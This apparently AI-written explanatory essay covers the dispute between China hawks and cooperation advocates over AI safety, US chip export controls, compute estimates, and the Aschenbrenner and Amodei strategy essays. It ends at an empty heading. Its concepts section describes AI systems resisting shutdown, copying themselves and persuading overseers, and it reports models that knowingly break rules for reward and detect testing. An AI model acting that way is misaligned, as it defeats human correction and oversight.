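# China hawks and advocates of international cooperation in AI safety

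## The two positions and the ideas behind them

People who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, disagree about how the United States should deal with China. Some want the United States to stay well ahead, chiefly by keeping China from getting the best AI chips, because they mainly fear an authoritarian state taking the lead. Critics call them China hawks, a label many of them reject. Others, the cooperation advocates, see the main danger as a race between the two countries that leaves no time to make the technology safe, and they want both governments to agree on limits.

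In 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In 2023 researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI. A commission that advises the US Congress called in November 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and that December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China. Calls for a slowdown in AI development reached Washington in September 2026, and Trump played them down. On 19 November his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of US chips in data centres abroad.

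At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest Chinese models, scored 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on a widely used index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025.

### The concepts

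Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Many on both sides expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could do the work of AI researchers, and better AI would then build better AI. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says its early stages are arguably already visible in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on.

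Loss of control is an outcome in which people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system. The system need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. Developers train a model by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so they can't tell from that behaviour which goal the model has. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have reason to resist being shut down, since a shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade the people overseeing it not to shut it down. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably for systems smarter than their makers. Rendall and colleagues point to current models that knowingly break rules to get reward, and to models that can often tell when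 someone is testing them.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. Talent, data and electricity matter as well, and China has plenty of all three. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the US company that makes the Claude models, explains why chips are nevertheless the bottleneck. Historically, most gains in capability have come from using more compute. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. American companies design the best chips, and making them takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China has no access to, and high-bandwidth memory, which China cannot yet produce at scale. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts the total processing performance of the chips produced by Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

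Some direct evidence supports the bottleneck. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI has already missed a release date, though one of the sources attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Not every hawk has thought chips decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that electricity and construction would limit the largest computing clusters. He thought that China could build faster than the United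 States and make do with older chips.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes two steps to such a lead. First, AI takes over AI research, so a small head start compounds. The leader then uses the same AI systems to develop weapons and missile defences, until it can disarm its opponents while losing little itself. A follower can stay just six months behind and still lose, because once progress speeds up, six months may bring as much invention as a decade used to.

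Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what such a gap means on a battlefield. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the US-led coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that a nuclear power could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI race survives, and countries have much less reason to race or to attack a front-runner.

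The security dilemma is an older idea from the study of international relations. Suppose a country that fears invasion moves troops to its border. Its neighbour cannot tell that the move is defensive, so it moves up troops of its own. The first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry, and war becomes more likely even though neither country wanted one.

### The case for an American lead

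One hawkish argument is that AI could strengthen dictatorships. Dictators have always needed people to do their policing, and people can refuse, defect or stage a coup. AI systems that obey one leader perfectly would remove that check. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could become permanent and extend its rule abroad. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and intercepted communications. It expects stronger AI to make such repression cheaper and more pervasive.

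The other part is about safety. Hawks agree with cooperation advocates that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic argues that if two countries are nearly level, companies will release models without prudent testing and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Hawks therefore want a larger US lead. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure one of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that the United States can "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. A pause of that length would use up nearly all of the average lead of the past few years, which was seven months.

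Hawks also doubt that China would take as much care if it led. Anthropic counted 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs that had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that, when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures concern misuse by people and are weak evidence of which country would keep control of a superintelligence. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese labs and gains commercially when they fall behind.

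Aschenbrenner calls the idea of a treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating, and that in a tight race, a country that cheated could reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for common safety rules.

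Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that the two halves of the hawkish case are hard to reconcile. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, he wrote that building AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

### The case against racing

Cooperation advocates answer that trying to win the race creates the danger the lead was supposed to guard against. Rendall and colleagues name three ways a race could go wrong. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might start a war, since a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage may prefer to strike first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a flashpoint. Third, both countries might lose control of the AI systems they build.

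They give most weight to loss of control, and they describe how racing would bring it closer. Unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI. A country that puts enormous value on finishing first therefore has less time for alignment and moves money and researchers away from it. Secrecy then cuts off public debate, and scientists in the two countries can no longer work together on safety. Even careful officials may come to accept a terrible gamble. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote a 2025 strategy paper on superintelligence, that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. (Whether racing pays even for a country that cares only about its own power is a separate argument, with its own models.)

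The plan to "cash in" a lead is, I think it is fair to say on the cooperation advocates' behalf, their best target.

This strategy works only if China does not react while the United States extends its lead, and only if the winner then chooses to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition would hold. They note that the Trump administration has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could tempt a would-be dictator in the United States.

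Rendall and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their own remedy. A moratorium would work only if inspectors could verify it and governments tolerated the inspections. In the long run, better algorithms may let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which an agreement about large computing clusters would not cover. They therefore put more hope in joint safety research, which could help even if arms control fails, because whoever reached superintelligence first would know more about how to align it.

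The two positions rest on different views about whether humans can control superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues distinguish a "dominance doctrine", which holds that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule, from an "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of it. Followers of the first assume that the builders can keep control, since otherwise it hardly matters who builds it. Safety-minded hawks mostly fall between the two, believing that a builder can keep control if it has time to spare. Followers of a third view, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation, so they don't find either side's fears very convincing.

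### Others who talk of beating China

Safety-minded hawks use the same slogans as people with quite different aims, some of whom invoke China to oppose regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety rules in which the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Safety-minded hawks want the lead so that some of it can be used for safety, while Andreessen sees safety rules as a way to lose it.

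The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He thinks safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his figures as a US compute advantage of about ten to one and safety rules that add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. Chip policy, by contrast, could move the American advantage anywhere between 30 to one and 1.7 to one. Alexander accuses his opponents of inconsistency because they object to safety rules in the name of the race but support selling chips to China. His figures cover only the modest rules then under discussion. A pause of several months would set the US back far more, as the hawks who want a lead in order to pause know.

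Chip sellers and their supporters argue that selling to China helps America win. If the United States refuses to sell, they say, China will build its own chip industry, whereas sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in domestic chips years before the controls began, and has not caught up. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a US Senate committee in December 2025, the month of the H200 decision, that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei has compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

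Safety advocates who oppose the chip sellers can end up using the language of the race. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the US government was determined to lose the race in the name of winning it, and said that anyone who put winning first should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, called this "a bizarre pair of claims" and a common kind of mistake in the AI safety community.

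### Several questions under one label

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against superintelligence, divides the AI safety community into a camp that would race to superintelligence "safely" and a camp that would not race at all. He adds that the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments to binding law. The division is clear enough on racing, but it predicts other opinions less well. A reader polled users of the forum where the post appeared. Of 39 respondents, 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safe US lab, 60% wanted a pause of some kind or no AGI ever, and 31% wanted some other regulation. The sample is tiny, and another reader objected that it left out the people with money and influence.

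The labels "hawk" and "cooperator" each cover views on whether to sell chips to China, how valuable an American lead is, whether a treaty could work, and what China's leaders want. Somebody can be hawkish on some of these questions and not on others. A supporter of a treaty may want chip controls in the meantime to allow time for negotiation, and may also think that limits on AI are easier to enforce while only a few companies make the chips. Anthropic supports both tighter controls and safety talks with Chinese experts, and argues that the talks will go best if the United States is far ahead. An advocate of cooperation can disagree that the lead should come first and still oppose selling chips to China.

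Even people who agree on export controls may disagree about their purpose. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for. Hurting China was one of the few aims that could unite Washington, so nobody had to say what success would look like. Zilan Qian, who writes on AI policy, objects to calling export controls "AI safety" at all, because the label makes Chinese counterparts suspicious of other safety work. Silicon Ranch's reply to her, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, insists that the controls are part of safety but accepts that Americans explain them badly.

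The two sides are closer on China's intentions than their rhetoric suggests, at least about the recent past. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, implying that it had not yet done so. Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to join the race whatever Washington does, once the technology's power is clear, while Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race could be what persuades Beijing to join.

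## US chip export controls and the dispute over whether they make AI safer

Export controls are the part of the hawkish programme that Washington has put into practice. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind them in speeches in autumn 2022. According to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, he wanted as large a lead over China as possible in key technologies, whereas earlier policy had aimed for a lead on a sliding scale. He also promised to limit the controls to a short list of critical technologies and guard those closely.

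### What the rules restrict

The Commerce Department issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. A week later the researcher Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), explained them in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a post on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Chinese customers could no longer buy chips above a certain performance, the software to design equivalents, the machines to manufacture them, or key parts for building such machines. The rules also bound foreign companies that used American technology and stopped US citizens from servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. Washington had already banned sales to China's military, and it widened the ban to the whole country because China deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations.

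The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it reached both of two limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second limit was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

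Nvidia kept selling chips to China by slowing the connections between them. Its A800 and H800 were almost as fast at arithmetic as the banned A100 and H100 but stayed under the limit on connection speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them in a year. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection-speed limit, so a chip above the arithmetic limit needed a licence however slow its connections were.

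Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but high memory bandwidth. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, while running a finished model for users (inference) depends more on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 is arguably better than the H100 for inference, and China bought around 1.5 million H20s.

Biden's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

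### From the H20 ban to the remote-access rule

The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the change to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America gains if China depends on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the same argument on television, saying he wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

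Chinese officials, who associate foreign-imposed addiction with the opium trade, told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. This complicates the argument for selling chips to keep China dependent, because Beijing can anticipate the dependence and refuse to buy them.

In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, which was a much bigger concession on paper because the chip has more than six times the computing power of an H20. Few of the chips arrived in the first half of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*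 (Quaggin, 2026) reported from the same hearing that the department had already approved sales. By November, three people with knowledge of the matter had accused Kessler of pressing his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in Malaysia until the administration tightened its rules on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters in China. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one, and centres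 already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The timing was odd because Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted. In one year, the administration had loosened the rules on selling chips to China and tightened the rules on renting them out.

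In June 2026 the US government also tried controlling AI models. A Commerce Department letter restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of Mythos's hacking ability. According to ChinaTalk's podcast, the letter took the most powerful model offline within a day. The government soon withdrew the restriction. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the episode did nothing about the real cyber risks and gave allies reason to doubt American suppliers. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) concludes more broadly that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

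### The part played by people worried about AI risk

Well before 2022, researchers worried about AI had identified computing power as something governments could control. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this idea, known as compute governance, to work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. According to the article, a concern about anyone misusing AI narrowed to a concern about China in 2021 and 2022.

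The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, connected these ideas to government. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the Oxford institute, founded it in 2019 with money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and the cybersecurity scholar Ben Buchanan all went from CSET to the Biden White House.

*Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, claims that the October 2022 rules "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. Its evidence is that officials well placed to shape the rules had written and spoken at length, as members or alumni of CSET, about using export rules to slow Chinese AI.

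On the EA Forum, some commenters responding to the magazine's charges accepted that CSET had contributed a lot to the controls and that tension with China was a fair worry. They rejected the claim that the controls had wrecked global supply chains, since falling profits at memory-chip makers looked like an ordinary slump in demand. They also denied that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whom the magazine had grouped with the movement, belonged to it. Another participant found this too convenient, arguing that if people influenced by a movement keep doing harmful things, the movement should not escape blame by disowning them one at a time.

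People from CSET were in a position to influence the policy and held views that favored it, but their careers are not evidence that fear of human extinction drove it. Sullivan's stated aim was a national lead in several technologies, including AI, and a commenter on Clare's post thought it very unlikely that officials had world-transforming AI in mind. Matheny had left in July 2022, three months before the rules appeared, to run RAND, a large policy research institute that now also works on export controls. The fairest version of the charge is that people worried about AI risk supplied ideas and staff to a government that wanted to contain China for its own reasons.

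### How large the gap is

Analysts compare AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how much 8-bit arithmetic they can do. China's share of the world total depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of leading AI computing power at just over 5%, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which includes China's own chips, puts China's share of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of a world total of about 20 million.

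| Source of China's computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The smuggling estimate is uncertain. ChinaTalk produced much of it by running a simulation 200,000 times with different guesses about the size of the trade. When news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, the median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI estimates a higher total of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its trade data are also inconsistent, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024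 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

People also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. According to ChinaTalk, delays over long distances probably rule them out for large training runs, though a reader replied that Chinese limits on sending data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Moonshot expects its releases to slow down without overseas computing power, which suggests that rented chips matter for developing models too.

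Chinese factories are far from filling the gap. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Counts of Chinese-made chips also overstate what Chinese industry produces, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made many of Huawei's 910B processors, which then reached China illegally, as a speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* points out.

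Applying Epoch AI's national shares to a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents gives the United States 14.4 million and China 2 million, a ratio of 7.2 to one. If Nvidia sold China a million H200s, China's stock would rise to 3 million and the ratio would fall to 4.8 to one. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same arithmetic speed, though more memory. The United States would need another 7.2 million H100-equivalents to restore the original ratio.

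The ratio depends on what would have happened to those chips otherwise. If American companies would have bought them, the US total is 13.4 million and the ratio drops to 4.5. If half of them only replace chips that Chinese companies would have smuggled or bought from Huawei, China gains 500,000 and the ratio is 5.8. A million H20s, each counted as 15% of one of those chips, would lower the ratio only to 6.7.

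A sale of a million H200s would amount to more than twice everything ChinaTalk thinks China has legally bought. At today's stocks, China would need about 6.5 million of them to lower the American advantage to 1.7 to one, the lowest ratio in Scott Alexander's range for the effects of chip policy. His worst case is therefore a long way off, but a single generous decision by Washington could remove a third of the American advantage.

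### The safety case and its weak points

The safety argument starts from this ratio. Export controls may lengthen the American lead and so buy time for safety work, but they don't require anyone to use the time that way. Neither the Biden administration nor its successor imposed or kept them to pause AI development, so anyone who supports them for this reason is betting that a later government or the companies will use the time for safety.

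Controls could also keep the number of frontier developers down, leaving fewer who might cut corners and fewer who would have to agree on limits. A commenter on poppinfresh's post argued for preferring American developers because OpenAI and DeepMind had at least invested in safety, while he knew of no major Chinese group that professed to care about extinction. Another reader replied by citing a 2019 statement of principles from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race".

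Supporters of controls also argue that they give the United States bargaining power. They say that China will agree to a mutual pause only if the alternative is a race it is losing, and that nobody gives up their weapons before the treaty. But a ban removes one kind of leverage, the threat to cut off supplies, which works only while China still buys American chips. The commenter who preferred American developers warned in 2022 that the United States would no longer be able to use chips to demand safety standards. The threat of winning the race remains after a ban, but it can also make a deal harder to reach. China is unlikely to accept a permanently inferior position, and the further ahead the United States is, the more it would have to give up in an equal deal.

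Some critics would therefore tie controls to a stated condition, much as governments tie sanctions to an invasion. China could have the chips only if it accepted international limits on AI. Washington has never made that offer. I find this the most useful suggestion in the dispute, since it would turn a general claim about leverage into a specific offer Beijing could accept or reject.

### What the controls may cost

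Some critics of the controls share the chip sellers' worry that a ban pushes China to build its own chips. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen China's AI effort because they deepen the dependence that motivates it. Alan Estevez, who ran the controls under Biden, responds much as Anthropic does. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he says China was moving towards self-sufficiency whatever Washington did.

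The figures partly support each side. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, and Beijing's orders not to buy Nvidia chips show that it will make sacrifices for independence. Yet Huawei's output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, and it is held back more by a lack of foreign memory chips and chipmaking machines than by a lack of motivation. There is a separate dispute over what the DeepSeek models proved about the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China, and argues that leaky enforcement is only part of the reason.

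The effect on the risk of war is harder to judge. Clare noted in 2022 that countries that trade less in critical goods have less to lose from fighting, but also that the moment when a rising power overtakes an established one may be especially dangerous, in which case controls that delay it could help keep the peace. He did not know which effect was larger, and the question is still unsettled.

Export controls may affect the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not have. China would suffer badly in such a crisis. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which gives it a reason to hold back. A ban on selling China the best Taiwanese chips weakens that reason, because China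 would already have lost access to them.

Zilan Qian's objection to the "AI safety" label concerns trust. As Silicon Ranch reports it, American researchers keep telling Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and expecting approval, or even help. The Americans reason that everyone wants to avoid extinction and that controls reduce the spread of dangerous AI, so everyone should support them. Silicon Ranch agrees that this is a blunder and says the Americans fail to ask who gets to "hold the keys". Two people can both want fewer people to control powerful AI and still disagree about who should control it. Qian's saying for this is "your butt decides your head", meaning that where you sit determines what you think.

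Silicon Ranch nevertheless defends the label, arguing that a policy can create winners and losers and still reduce the risk of catastrophe. It compares controls to nuclear non-proliferation, where governments restrict weapons but still cooperate on reactor safety. It ranks controls with engagement first, controls alone second, and engagement alone third. Different organisations can handle controls and engagement, so a Chinese researcher need not discuss safety with the people who are withholding the chips.

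Some evidence suggests that the controls have not ended exchange between China and the West on AI safety. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential Chinese technology account earnestly summarised Dario Amodei's January essay on AI risk and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is among the most vocal supporters of the controls. The Cairo Review essay, which is critical of the controls, notes that China presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the first ban. However, sympathy among Chinese readers does not amount to trust between negotiators, and neither example shows how much cooperation there would have been without the controls.

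Silicon Ranch also accepts Qian's point that holding back China's current models needlessly harms engagement, because it considers those models well below a dangerous level. It suggests that the United States refuse to sell chips to China but let Chinese companies rent them widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The United States would keep the hardware, and China could continue developing its models. American policy has been the opposite since 19 November 2026, with approvals for H200 sales and a licence requirement for large-scale rental.

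## The essays that argued for a democratic lead, and the replies

Washington restricted chips without settling what an American lead in AI was for, and two essays in 2024 offered an answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June, and Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October. Both want democracies to reach the most powerful AI first and then offer their rivals a deal from a position of strength, but they would ask Beijing for quite different things.

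### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the speed of AI progress. He expects AI to take over research, after which billions of artificial scientists would produce a century's worth of military advances in less than ten years. Elsewhere in the series he defends this forecast by "counting OOMs" (orders of magnitude), which, as Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, means counting tenfold increases in effective compute. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China, he mostly takes the speed as given, though he grants in passing that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction might slow progress.

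Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected within two months that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. By January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But that is weak evidence about progress in weapons, which people still have to build and test.

Aschenbrenner argues by analogy that speed would lead to military dominance. But in the Gulf War, his main example, the weapons already existed and Iraq had no nuclear deterrent. To extend the argument to a nuclear-armed China, he lists possible inventions: sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missile launchers, and factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Any of these may be possible, but he doesn't ask what China would do in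 the meantime to protect its weapons. James Fearon bases his objection on this omission.

He argued in much more detail that China could compete. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre features, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He thought these would be enough even if they cost two or three times as much for the same performance, because making the chips accounts for only a small part of the cost of a data centre. He said it was an open question how many China could produce, and the number has turned out to matter a great deal. He also wondered in a footnote why Washington was not restricting foreign high-bandwidth memory, and a lack of that memory now holds Huawei back.

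Aschenbrenner thought China could also steal American AI secrets. He wrote that a spy could pass on the essential recipe for a frontier model in a one-hour call, and that American labs would leak key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run a programme to build superintelligence, says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading labs. Aschenbrenner was right that China would stay in the race, though he underrated its shortage of chips.

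Aschenbrenner gives the least support to the claim that matters most for safety, that a government with a long lead would stop to check its systems. He explains well why a narrow lead is dangerous: a country needs time for these checks, and it would have that time with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He doesn't show that a government would use the time this way. In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he imagines officials whose alignment tests look ambiguous. They are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they hear that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead. He wants a government-led project to make such decisions because competition could push private labs to rush ahead, but he admits he is not confident the government would make them well.

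His premises are also in tension. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, every month spent on safety increases the risk of losing.

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty is stronger. The arms cuts of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. If both had cut to nearly zero, cheating could have given one of them an overwhelming advantage. He thinks AI resembles the second case. That is true only if a country could gain such an advantage before others noticed and responded, which he asserts more than he examines.

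His alternative is a deal made once an American victory is clear, modeled on the atomic age. Close allies would first pool their resources, as Britain and America did for the bomb under the Quebec Agreement. They would then promise not to use superintelligence against other countries, including dictatorships, that gave up their own superintelligence projects.

Aschenbrenner's plan has the same problem he sees in treaties. He doesn't trust China to keep an agreement it could gain by breaking, but nothing would force the United States to keep its own promises once it had won. A hawk could reply that China would have no better option by then. That is true once China has lost, but it gives China a reason to act while it is still losing. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, since a country that is falling behind could try to disable the leader's computing clusters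 before it is too late. His offer would therefore have to reach Beijing after it had given up hope of winning but before it decided to attack.

He also says that nuclear weapons provide the only precedent that has worked. The United States launched Atoms for Peace, its offer of civilian nuclear technology, in 1953, four years after the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union later helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a nuclear power. The two rivals worked together to restrain other countries, but neither made the other give up the bomb. This makes the treaty a poor precedent for what Aschenbrenner wants from China, though it is a good one for keeping superintelligence from North Korea.

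### Amodei's entente

In Amodei's plan, a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei calls this the "entente strategy", a name he credits to a forthcoming RAND paper, and describes it as his "current guess" at the best approach.

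*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a sympathetic response, highlights Amodei's proposal to use AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then use the same technology to defeat their censorship. Its author had not seen this idea in print before. Amodei imagines every dissident carrying an unblockable AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević.

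Aschenbrenner would promise China non-interference in its affairs, whereas Amodei hopes the bargain will help bring about an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed. China's leaders regard that collapse as the fate they must avoid. Amodei would therefore be asking them to accept an offer that might end their rule, and they might prefer to be poor and isolated, or to fight.

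Amodei wants democracies ahead because he sees nothing in AI that naturally favours freedom, and he notes that it makes surveillance and propaganda easier. But he assumes that the coalition would hold together, that it could turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one, and that the AI would do what the coalition wanted. The essay is about how well things could go, and he begins the section on peace by supposing that AI has already improved health and reduced poverty. He outlines the entente without discussing slowing AI development or losing control of AI.

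### What Amodei changed in 2026

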